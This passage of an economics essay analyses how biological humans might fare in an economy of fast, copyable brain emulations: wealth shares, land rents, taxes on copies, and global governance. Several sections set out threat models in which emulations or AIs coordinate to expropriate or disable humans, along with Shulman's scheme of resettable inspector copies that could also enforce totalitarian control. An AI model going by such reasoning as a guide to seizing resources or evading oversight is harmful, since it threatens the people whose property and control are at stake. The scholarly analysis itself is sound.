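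The formula treats all biological humans as equally thrifty, and the result changes greatly if they are not. Suppose half of human wealth belongs to people who reinvest nearly everything and half to people who reinvest 80%. The average reinvestment rate still starts at 90%, but after 49 years at 45%, biological humans would own 82% of all wealth instead of half. Nearly all of that would belong to the savers. The spenders' share of the world's wealth would fall from 45% to 1%. Trammell describes a similar process in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some rich people compete for status by spending and others by owning more than anyone else, and he expects wealth to accumulate with the second group. Thrifty families could therefore keep the human share high for a very long time, but the average person would own little of it.

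The two groups may also earn different returns. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) lists several ways for machines to gain resources from humans. Machines might be more productive or more patient, or they might use superior intelligence to extract payments that a well-informed owner would refuse. If the emulations who manage human assets kept a tenth of the returns as fees, and the owners reinvested 90% of the rest, human wealth would grow at 81% of the rate of return. With returns of 45% a year, the two groups would then reach parity in 26 years instead of 49, even if the managers spent their fees.

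Either biological humans or emulations could prove the more patient investors. The month it takes for money to double would feel like decades to a fast emulation, but only like a month to a biological human. Hanson expects emulations to entrust long-term investments to a few very slow members of their society, and biological humans are naturally slow. But biological humans are also numerous and varied, and most have living expenses to cover, while selection among self-financing emulation lineages would keep favouring those that reinvest the most.

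### Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can lose this kind of competition. Its competitors may gradually acquire the resources it already holds until it has none left and dies out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the group may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of total wealth keeps falling. In the reinvestment example, biological humans lose only in the second way, and they get richer every year even as their share falls.

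Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster when the losers are eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and leisure. He accepts in a footnote that strict property rights might confine the losses to resources that the losers never owned. The losers might also claim some new territory, but the more efficient winners would eventually reach the rest first.

But an emulation can be a eudaemonic agent too. If happy, sociable emulations owned 99% of everything, biological humans would have been outcompeted in the second sense, but Bostrom would have little reason to object. Someone who cares especially about biological humans may still mind that they had lost influence, even though their lives could keep improving.

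A smaller share can be a larger amount only for things that become more plentiful as the economy grows. When something is in fixed supply, a smaller share is always a smaller amount. If every owner spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, land will be divided in proportion to wealth. When the human share of wealth falls from 90% to 50%, four ninths of the land that humans used will pass to their rivals, even though humans can now afford 387 million times as many computers. For land and energy, losing in Bostrom's second sense gradually becomes losing in the first.

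### Korinek's model of humans and machines

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats them the same way. Both take in resources, supply labour, and multiply or die out depending on how much they take in. A person needs food and housing, and a machine needs electricity and spare parts. In his simplest case, output is

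Y = T<sup>α</sup> (A<sub>h</sub>L<sub>h</sub> + A<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>

Here T is land or energy in fixed supply, L<sub>h</sub> and L<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of humans and machines, and each A measures how productive humans or machines are. Each population stays constant when its members get exactly what they need to replace themselves.

Take 100 plots of land and set α to one half. A person needs 1 unit of output and a machine needs 0.1, but both do the same work. Everyone receives a wage equal to what one more worker would add to output, and landowners receive the rest as rent. The populations then settle at these levels:

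| Land that humans own | Humans | Machines | Wage | Rent per plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no machines | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All | 278 | 2,222 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Half | 203 | 5,560 | 0.07 | 3.80 |
| 21% | 100 | 8,000 | 0.06 | 4.50 |
| 10% | 50 | 9,020 | 0.05 | 4.76 |
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 5.00 |

Humans benefit from machines as long as humans own all the land. The wage falls to a tenth of what a person needs, but rents rise so much that the same land supports nearly three times as many people. Korinek remarks that humans may own the machines in this case, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", free to sell their labour but with no land. The second reading fits Hanson's emulations well.

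As machines acquire land, the number of people falls. In this example, people can lose nearly four fifths of the land before fewer of them survive than in a world without machines. Someone who owns no land is in trouble much earlier, because her wage, which would have rented a whole plot before the machines came, now rents between a hundredth and a twenty-fifth of one. Vladimir, a reader of Caplan's 2011 post, made the same point about rent and added that people would still need somewhere to live even if factories could make food on hardly any land.

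Korinek also states a more general result. As machines keep improving, human wages and human numbers both tend toward zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so humans keep all the rents.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the goods people need.
- Machines cannot do without some good that only human labour can produce.

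The first condition looks stronger than necessary. If people in the example kept a tenth of the land and machines became ten times more productive, rents would rise and that tenth would support nearly 480 people instead of 50. At worst, people who own land can farm it themselves. The bleak result must therefore depend on machines acquiring more of the land over time, which under honest trade happens only if owners sell it. Biological humans who consumed more of their returns than their rivals did would be selling their land gradually.

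Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least at first, as he says in a 2016 interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (*Q&A With Robin Hanson*). A reader of Overcoming Bias doubts that this could last. He calculates that if industry doubled every month from its present size, emulations could surround the sun with thin solar cells in about two years, and he expects them to cover most of the Earth as well. That is speculative, but with monthly doubling, no resource would stay unused for long. Even emulations who never left their cities would compete with farmers for sunlight and cooling water if they bought enough power.

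Korinek argues that emulations would not need human customers, since in the last row of his example the economy works perfectly well with machines producing only for machines. Hanson gave a similar answer to a commenter who asked what all those emulations would be making. He wrote that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to exist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

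### Paying for a human touch

Korinek's third condition raises the possibility that some work will always need a biological human. Economists have argued about this since late 2025, when Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay predicting that labour's share of income would fall to zero. The essay was about AI, but much of the argument applies to emulations.

Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. For labour's share to vanish, machines must either replace people perfectly or accumulate forever. They will accumulate forever only if investors always earn enough to make saving worthwhile, which he puts at perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. A shortage of land could push returns below that. Rapid progress also makes older machines obsolete, and investors have to recover that loss too. Capital's share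 might therefore stop rising at 60% or 70%.

Emulations come close to meeting Albrecht's other condition, at least for desk work. His claim that labour would then be worthless is too strong, because in Hanson's model a person still earns whatever an emulation earns for the same work. But if there were 999 emulations for every biological worker, biological humans would receive a thousandth of all wages. The total labour share could stay at today's level while the human part of it almost disappeared.

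That leaves work that customers want from a biological human in particular. Writing for Forethought, Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such work could be enough to keep the labour share high. He measures a consumer's satisfaction as

10(1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>)

K is the amount of machine-made goods she gets and L is the amount of human service. Machines can give her up to ten units of satisfaction and humans only one. But there is at most one worker per person, so L cannot grow, while K can. Once she has plenty of machine-made goods, doubling them cuts the value of one more by more than half, so she spends less on them in total. If L stays at 1, her spending divides as follows:

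| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell does not expect this to happen, because other things are scarce too, such as natural resources, historic objects and clear flight paths. Mining already makes up 1.2% of the American economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Armies, lawyers and advertisers can absorb any amount of machinery, because each side wants more than its opponent has. Some buyers also have unlimited demand, and one of his examples is a utilitarian who spends her fortune on creating happy artificial minds. Many buyers in an emulation economy would have similar demand, since any lineage that wanted more members would always have a use for another computer.

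Time is also scarce. Someone who spends an hour watching a human pianist gives up an hour of whatever machines can offer, and Trammell expects those alternatives to become extraordinarily good. People might then turn down even a free concert by a human pianist, just as few people today would replace their car with a free horse.

Trammell's most general argument is that inventors find substitutes for anything that gets expensive enough. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although no other company is allowed to make it. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that everyone would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on songs. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. But people also made those new goods, so this history cannot show how much customers will value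 the human touch once machines do everything else. Trammell grants that chess may be a counterexample, since people spend more to watch human players than to watch better computer ones.

His result requires human service to be scarce, and he does not consider that emulations could end that scarcity. If audiences accepted an emulated pianist as human, she could be copied for every listener, and biological musicians would have to persuade customers that a biological body matters. Emulations have human tastes but would be unlikely customers for biological musicians. Most would have little money, and to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a five-minute piece played by a biological pianist would seem to last more than 80 hours.

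If biological humans were the only customers for human services, they would mostly be paying each other. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, one speaker describes a human economy of baristas and ballerinas alongside a machine economy that builds the factories. Suppose the machine economy produces 100 units of goods a year and biological humans own enough of it to claim 10. If they save nothing and spend half their income on each other's services, they earn 10 units in wages, and the human labour share of total income is 9%. If they spend nine tenths of their income that way, they earn 90 in wages and the share rises to 47%. In both cases they get only 10 of the 100 units of goods. Their claim on food, energy and computers would depend on what they owned, even if they valued each other's company enough to make the labour share high.

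### People who own nothing

Hanson's reassuring statements are usually about biological humans as a group. In the MIT interview he says that all humans must retire quickly but are "collectively" rich, and several of Caplan's readers asked in 2011 what would become of the individuals who weren't. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* rewrote his slogan as Simon for capital and Malthus for labour, which it said was Karl Marx's view of where economies were heading. This version is more accurate, because a lineage of emulations that owned a power station would be rich, and a biological human with only her labour to sell would be worse off than the emulations, since she costs more to keep alive.

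Very fast growth would also magnify small differences in savings. Suppose a person can no longer earn wages, needs $10,000 a year to live on, and earns 45% a year on her savings. She would need about $22,200 to live on the returns alone. If she started with $20,000, she would have to draw down her savings a little more each year and would run out of money in the seventh. If she started with $25,000, she would have $4.7 million after 20 years. If savings doubled every month, she would need only one month's expenses at the start. These figures assume constant prices, however, and if she had to rent her home, the rent might grow faster than her savings.

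In 2016 ChrisA, one of Caplan's readers, argued that people without emulations could not end up worse off than they are now. If emulation owners refuse to trade, everyone else can carry on as before, and if they do trade, both sides must gain. This argument resembles Restrepo's about a zone without AI, and it has the same problem with land. A tenant farmer whose landlord can get ten times the rent from a data centre loses her farm without having traded with an emulation.

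Demand for human services might help people without property more than anything else the market offers. If owners receive 10 units of goods and spend half their income on singers, nurses and waiters who own nothing, 5 units go to the people they hire. The total is unchanged, but far more people can live on it. Trammell warns, however, that most of this spending could go to a few star entertainers, in which case ordinary wages would dwindle as they would if nobody preferred human workers. Owners might also prefer robots for routine jobs. Trammell expects that nearly everyone will eventually prefer a driverless car to a human driver, once a robot can help with the luggage.

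People would have little time to start saving once they saw emulations coming. Hanson thinks the change could take only five years, so he advises making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance against it. Insurers could cover this risk more easily than most disasters if they kept their reserves in companies that make computer hardware and energy. Emulations would put their customers out of work but also multiply the value of those reserves, so a small premium paid early might support someone for life. Ordinary unemployment insurance would not do this, because it relies on contributions from people who are still working.

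## Property rights, taxes and limits on copying

Biological humans can live on rents and investments only while someone enforces their property rights. In an emulation economy they would be a small, slower-thinking minority who did almost none of the work but, at first, owned most of the wealth. Emulations could probably take that wealth if they agreed among themselves to do it, so whether humans keep it depends on what emulations would lose by trying.

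### Why emulations might respect human property

Hanson compares biological humans to today's retirees. Workers could kill retirees and take their savings. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, he says they don't because such an attack would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that workers also rely on, and because many workers have retired friends and relatives. Emulations might spare biological humans for the same reasons if they shared courts and banks with them and stayed in touch.

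In a blog post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson adds that robbing a whole group is difficult and risky. The robbers must agree on a victim rich enough to be worth robbing. If the victims have friends everywhere, they will hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, and suggest robbing someone else. Success would also set a precedent. In 1994, Hanson gave the example of short people who revolt and kill all the tall people, then have to wonder whether blond people will be next.

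*The case for AI property rights* discusses why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which it puts at roughly $1 trillion, even though they could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. The essay's main answer is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterward, so people would stop working and investing. It cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the government seized factories and crops, production collapsed, and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

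None of this requires emulations to like humans or share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree would care more about whether the locals respected her property than about their opinions.

Hanson told MIT IDE that emulations would also retire, moving to a slower speed after perhaps a subjective century of work. Slate Star Codex calculates that if a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents, which $10 in savings would earn at 1% interest. Like biological humans, these retirees would live on savings and react slowly to events. Workers who expected to retire this way would have a selfish reason to oppose any law that let fast minds rob slow ones.

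### Where the comparison with retirees is weak

Today's retirees own a fraction of the world's wealth, but biological humans might begin the emulation era with nearly all of it. Emulations as a group would gain from seizing human property only if the human share of wealth were larger than the fraction of all wealth that the seizure destroyed. If humans owned 80%, emulations could seize everything, destroy half of it in the process, and still end up with two and a half times their original wealth. If humans owned only 5%, a seizure that destroyed more than 5% of all wealth would leave emulations poorer. The incentive to seize human property would be strongest at the start, though emulations would then be few and would still remember their biological families.

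Robbery would also be easier if everyone could see where it would stop. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, examines which parts of Hanson's argument would work for minds without human sympathies. It describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being attacked. Breaking that promise is risky for any kind of mind, because a plotter must recruit a majority before anyone reports her. But if society has one obvious dividing line, people can guess which side others will take without plotting. They also have less reason to fear a second robbery, because there may be no other line as clear.

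The distinction between people with bodies and people without them is very clear, so emulations might seize biological humans' property without fearing for their own. *The case for AI property rights* gives a historical warning. The United States took the land of the Cherokee, despite its treaties with them, and sent them to Oklahoma. White Americans did not conclude that their own farms would be taken next, and the American economy kept growing. The paper still argues that the policy was costly and probably unwise.

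Friendships between emulations and biological humans might make the division between the two groups less sharp, but differences in speed would strain those friendships. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a friend who takes a minute to answer would seem to take almost 17 hours. Slower emulations could keep in touch more easily. The LessWrong post suggests that humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, and in much more danger if each group had its own laws.

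Emulations might also find it easier than other minds to plot a seizure of property. *The case for AI property rights* predicts that AI systems will struggle to coordinate because they can't fully reveal what they know or bind themselves to keep promises. It grants that AIs with no coordination problems would have no reason to preserve property rights, but argues that a large advantage in coordination need not lead to robbery. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and his property is still safe. A superorganism might come close to having no coordination problems, because its members share tested loyalties and accept deletion, and a single lineage with a billion members could plan a seizure without trusting a stranger.

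In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other, whatever the other does, although both would suffer from the conflict. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. The two sides could then make many small trades, and each would lose future trades by disabling the other.

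The same reasoning supports rights for emulations, but it is weaker once human labour is nearly worthless. People would still have land and power stations to rent out, but emulations that seized them would no longer have to pay rent. Respect for human property would therefore have to rest more on fear of setting a precedent than on gains from trade. The property rights that give emulations a stake in the law would also let them buy the land humans live on. In Korinek's model, the human population shrinks as machines acquire land.

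### Forty generations in a year

Caplan's main objection, in his first Econlib review, is that emulations would have so much time in which to change their minds. Even if each generation of them had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he puts the risk at about 40% in a calendar year. This assumes about 100 generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, a year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years each. If each generation has a 1% chance of taking everything, the chance that human property survives the year is

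0.99<sup>40</sup> = 0.67

so the risk of expropriation is about 33%. Smaller risks add up in the same way:

| Risk in each generation | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 33% |
| 1% | 33% | 55% |

To keep the two-year risk below 5%, the risk per generation would have to stay below about 0.064%. That is roughly one expropriation every 39,000 subjective years, whereas the oldest surviving law code is about 4,000 years old.

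Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees. In his Econlib rejoinder, Caplan wrote that his argument made it likely that humans would be wiped out within a year, and asked Hanson where the argument went wrong. Caplan's figure of 40% for the first year is a little too low to count as "likely", but the same annual risk adds up to 64% over two years.

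The calculation assumes that every generation faces the same independent risk, which may exaggerate the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that emulations build a badly flawed legal system, in which each generation has a 10% risk of expropriating humans, and a 90% chance that they build a sound one with no such risk. The risk in the first generation is still 1%, but the risk over the year is only about 10%. If a society has respected human property for ten generations, it probably has the sound system. In a summary of his views for Econlib, Caplan argues instead that the risk would rise within a few generations, as emulations developed a separate identity and social network.

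Forty may also be too many generations. Human generations differ because old people die and children grow up with different ideas. Emulations need not die, and employers can keep starting workers from the same archived state. If most minds are spurs that live for a few hours, most of the population might hold the opinions its originals held when they were last saved. The emulations who run governments and large firms would need to remember more, so their opinions could drift much further.

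The speed of emulations endangers human shareholders even if opinions change slowly. Emulations running a thousand times faster than humans could spend three subjective months debating whether to abolish human shareholdings, then vote, all within about two hours of calendar time. A constitution could require a calendar year between proposing such a change and voting on it, but these emulations would have to tolerate a delay of a thousand subjective years.

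### Losing wealth without a theft

Biological humans could also lose most of the economy even if everyone obeyed the law. Landed aristocrats held much of the capital and political power in their countries when the Industrial Revolution began. Within two centuries they had become a minor force in most industrial countries, because much of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people founded.

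An owner can try to avoid this by buying a little of everything. But today's index funds hold established companies, and most of the growth in an economic upheaval may come from new ones. Some of these will need so little outside money that the founders keep most of the shares. The original owners then fall behind even if they save every penny they earn. Suppose they start with all the wealth, and newcomers keep a fixed part of the new wealth each time the economy doubles:

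| Part of new wealth that newcomers keep | Original owners' share after 24 doublings | Growth in their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 15 million-fold |
| 10% | 29% | 4.9 million-fold |
| 50% | 0.1% | 17,000-fold |

This takes two years with monthly doublings. In the last row, the original owners become 17,000 times richer but own almost none of the economy they financed.

Emulated founders would probably keep less than half of the gains. A software company can grow today with little equipment, but an emulation firm would need hardware for every worker. Its founder, having earned close to subsistence wages all her life, would have to borrow or rent almost everything. If many founders competed for scarce hardware, land and energy, much of the gain would go to the owners of those resources. The aristocrats' decline is also an imperfect guide, because voters, tax collectors and industrialists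 all contributed to it.

Control is harder to keep than income. In the hour a biological investor spends reading a business plan, a fast emulated founder lives through six weeks, so investors would have to let emulated fund managers choose their investments. The managers could issue new shares to themselves or steer the best opportunities to their own lineages. Each owner would lose only a little, so few would find it worth investigating. Owners might keep their legal title long after losing any real say in what their companies did.

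A government could limit the loss by taking a small stake in every new firm and sharing it among its citizens. Citizens would then own part of companies that never sell shares to the public. But the government would have to find every new firm, including those that exist for only a few calendar days.

### Bostrom's case against leaving it to the market

Secure property rights would protect biological humans who own property, but not necessarily eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and leisure. People who care about such lives could pay for them, for example by supporting emulations who paint or raise children. Bostrom gives three reasons why this support may not be enough.

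One is that minds that give up everything except work would become powerful and might steal from the others, either openly or by getting laws passed in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so he expects them to lose more from theft than they gained.

Values also drift. A lineage that loves leisure today may stop loving it, or create copies that never do. If 1% of such lineages gave up leisure in each generation and no others took it up, only half would still love leisure after 69 generations, or about 21 months at a thousand times human speed. The number would stay steady only if equally many other lineages came to love leisure.

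The last problem is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $50 to ensure that human-like minds survive, and a fund that could ensure it would cost each of them $20. If they all paid, each would gain $30. But one person's $20 is only a millionth of the fund and buys her a benefit worth a small fraction of a cent, so she keeps her money and hopes that others will give. This problem would be smaller if wealth were very concentrated, since someone who owned a tenth of the world could pay for the whole fund herself. Free riding doesn't stop anyone from paying for her own leisure.

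Bostrom thinks an attempt to prevent purely productive minds from arising would fail. Even without copying errors, learning and new combinations of modules would sometimes produce such minds, unless society banned experiments and stopped changing. He also sees no ethical way to get rid of existing people who would give up leisure to multiply.

He would therefore change what competition rewards, mainly in the outsourcing of mental work to rented modules. He prefers taxing modules and subsidising human-like minds to a ban, because modules would do many jobs better. Suppose a whole mind costs 100 units a day, and a team of modules can do the same work for 30 if it is translation or 90 if it is drafting contracts. A tax of 15 on each team raises these prices to 45 and 105. Modules keep the translation work, whole minds win back the contracts, and the government collects 15 from each team of translators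 to spend on the subsidy. Customers pay 10 units more for contracts, as they would under a ban, but translation rises by 15 instead of 70.

The subsidy would need a limit. Bostrom points out that a guaranteed income for emulations who may copy themselves freely would bankrupt any government. A payment for each human-like mind has the same flaw, because a lineage could collect more money by making more contented copies. The government could set a fixed total or pay each lineage a fixed amount, but it would then have to decide which minds count as human-like, and lineages would learn to pass the test.

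Bostrom would tax minds that lack human pleasures only if they take over resources that eudaemonic agents need. He compares those that don't to the other species that people benefit from today.

### Taxing copies

Hanson proposed a simpler tax in 1994. He wrote that if voters demanded action against emulations, politicians should tax emulations and their copies instead of forbidding them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without emulations. He admitted that governments often fail to identify the losers.

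If there were 1,000 emulations for every biological human, a tax of just five cents an hour on each emulation would raise $50 an hour per biological human. Hanson notes that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. But if wages are already the lowest that lineages will accept, much of the burden would fall on customers. If no lineage will make copies for less than $1.10 an hour, the tax would raise the price of their work to $1.15. Customers would buy less of it, so the main effect on emulations would be that fewer exist.

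Hanson and Hughes disagree about whether it is a loss if limits on copying prevent vast numbers of people from existing. Hanson thinks it is good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he counts this against a policy, though not decisively. Hughes replies that people who might exist have no rights, and he would accept such limits.

Hanson also warned in 1994 that especially heavy taxes on emulations might be unwise, because a group that the law singles out is more likely to rebel. This risk would be hard to avoid with a tax on copies that had to support a large human population. A tax on electricity, land or computing hardware would partly avoid it, because the law would treat emulations and biological owners of data centres the same way. Emulations would still pay most of the tax because they use most of those resources.

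### Who counts as poor

Hughes wants a basic income and redistribution from rich to poor, whatever kind of body or hardware they have. Hanson answers that it isn't clear who the poor would be. His reasons are easier to see with made-up numbers:

| | Income a year | Cost of living | Income as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological human without property | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 |
| One emulation | $1,100 | $1,000 | 1.1 |
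| Its lineage of a million copies | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | 1.1 |

The emulation has the lowest income, but only the biological human can't afford to live. If each lineage counts as one person, the emulation is part of a lineage that is a billionaire. Hanson tentatively thinks that copies diverge quickly enough to count as separate people. He also thinks biological humans' higher cost of living matters less if they could become emulations but refuse to. Hughes partly agrees, but worries that voters would turn against emulation if it meant treating everyone who kept a body as undeserving.

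Hughes concedes that lineages are a serious problem for democracy too. If each copy had a vote, a lineage could win an election by buying computers to run more copies, and a majority of emulations could legally tax away human property. He suggests that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. This would protect human voters, but it would also make the distinction between humans and emulations part of the constitution.

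A basic income for every emulation would lead to the bankruptcy that Bostrom describes unless copying were limited, so Hughes's programme depends on such limits. Hanson doubts that governments could enforce them cheaply. He guesses that regulation could raise wages to at most ten times the unregulated level, for example from $1 a year to $10. Hughes thinks cheap surveillance could make enforcement easier. As an example, he says that he speeds to work every day and has had only two tickets in ten years, but a tracker in every car could catch him each time. Voters would then have to decide how much enforcement they wanted, which he considers a proper question for democracy.

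### Whether delay would help

Hanson argues that banning emulation until society is ready would make the eventual change more sudden, because computers would keep improving during the ban. Suppose the first emulations could work for $200 an hour, about what a senior professional costs, and hardware prices halve every two years. Without a ban, emulations would first compete with the best-paid workers and would take almost seven years to reach $20 an hour. After a 20-year ban, they would cost about 20 cents an hour and could undercut nearly all desk workers as soon as the ban ended. Hanson thinks sudden transitions carry a higher risk of war and unrest.

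He also expects delay to increase inequality, because cheaper hardware would strengthen the advantage of being scanned early. But if scanning also becomes much cheaper during the ban, thousands of people could become emulations in the first week, and no small group would get such a lead.

The argument about suddenness counts against a ban that ends all at once, but less against slowing the change after it has begun, which Hughes says he would favour if the economy started doubling every few weeks. A government could license a million copies in the first year and twice as many each year after that, which would take 13 years to reach eight billion. It could sell the licences to raise money for people who lost their jobs. But if a copy earned $50 an hour and cost $1 to run, an unlicensed one would be worth $49 an hour to whoever hid it, and the incentive to hide copies would grow as hardware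 became cheaper.

Delay also has a benefit that Hanson's argument leaves out. Twenty years would give people time to buy assets or insurance against losing their wages, as he advises.

### Countries that opt out

All these policies are vulnerable to competition from abroad. Hanson says that minimum wages for emulations would fail if any country offered a "free wage zone", so they would require global governance. Hughes, who disputes much else in the debate, agrees with him on this point.

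Bostrom argues that a country can protect leisure or whole minds within its borders, but if this makes it less productive, selection starts again among countries. Those that pursue only output grow faster, and the others lose influence or give up their policies, perhaps in anticipation of falling behind. Shulman adds that a country that allowed superorganisms might become powerful enough to disarm those that banned them.

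How quickly this would happen depends on whether a policy slows growth or only wastes output. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one has policies that slow its growth by a tenth. After the faster country's economy has doubled 24 times, it is more than five times as large as the other. That takes 360 years at today's pace, but two years if the economy doubles every month. A policy that wastes a tenth of output without slowing technical progress does less harm. In Hanson's growth model, with machine workers in every job, the country would end up about 37% poorer than its rival, because it would also have less to invest, but it would then grow at the same rate. It might survive for a long time if nobody attacked it.

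Movement across borders may be the more urgent problem. An emulation can emigrate as fast as a network can send the file, and so can a firm's whole staff. Land and power stations can't move, which is another reason to tax them instead of copies. Countries could also tax imports from places without copying limits, much as some now tax imports based on the pollution from making them. This would work only if the countries with limits were a large enough market to influence the others.

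### A world authority and its dangers

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, or single global authority, could keep such policies in place permanently. It would have no outside competitors, so it could give up some output without being overtaken. It could be a conventional world government, but Bostrom also mentions a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, and a moral code that people everywhere enforce. A singleton could interfere very little in daily life as long as it kept the ability to step in.

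He thinks a war for resources might have much the same outcome. Eudaemonic agents and others would both look for useful allies, so they would probably not fight as two opposing sides. If emulations could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might secure a guaranteed place in the winning one, and a treaty would achieve the same result without a war.

Shulman describes how such a treaty might work. Two countries that don't trust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies of their ruling lineages. Each team would run inside a program whose code both sides could read, and any member could warn the world of a violation. Messages would be short and public, so that inspectors could not hide secrets in them. Operators would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state, erasing any military secrets they had seen. A country could then admit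 inspectors without helping its enemies, and many countries could extend the system into a singleton.

This would remove a major obstacle to limits on copying, since there could be an inspector for every other resident. But the same inspectors could serve a tyrant. Dictatorships often weaken because officers change sides or a new generation stops believing in the cause. A government that replaced its police every few hours with fresh copies of one loyal officer would have neither problem. Shulman says that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom also warns that a singleton, while reducing some risks, would raise the chance of lasting global oppression.

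A singleton formed by emulations would preserve the values they held when they agreed to stop competing, and competition might already have changed those values by then. Shulman therefore suggests choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully, so that benevolent ones form the first superorganisms.

A singleton would also weaken Hanson's argument for the safety of human property, which assumes that robbers fear the rest of society and worry about being robbed next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that an agent more powerful than everyone else combined has no such fear. Biological humans would then keep their property only if the singleton wanted them to. A singleton that followed Bostrom's aims might not want this, since happy emulations are eudaemonic agents too and cost much less to support.
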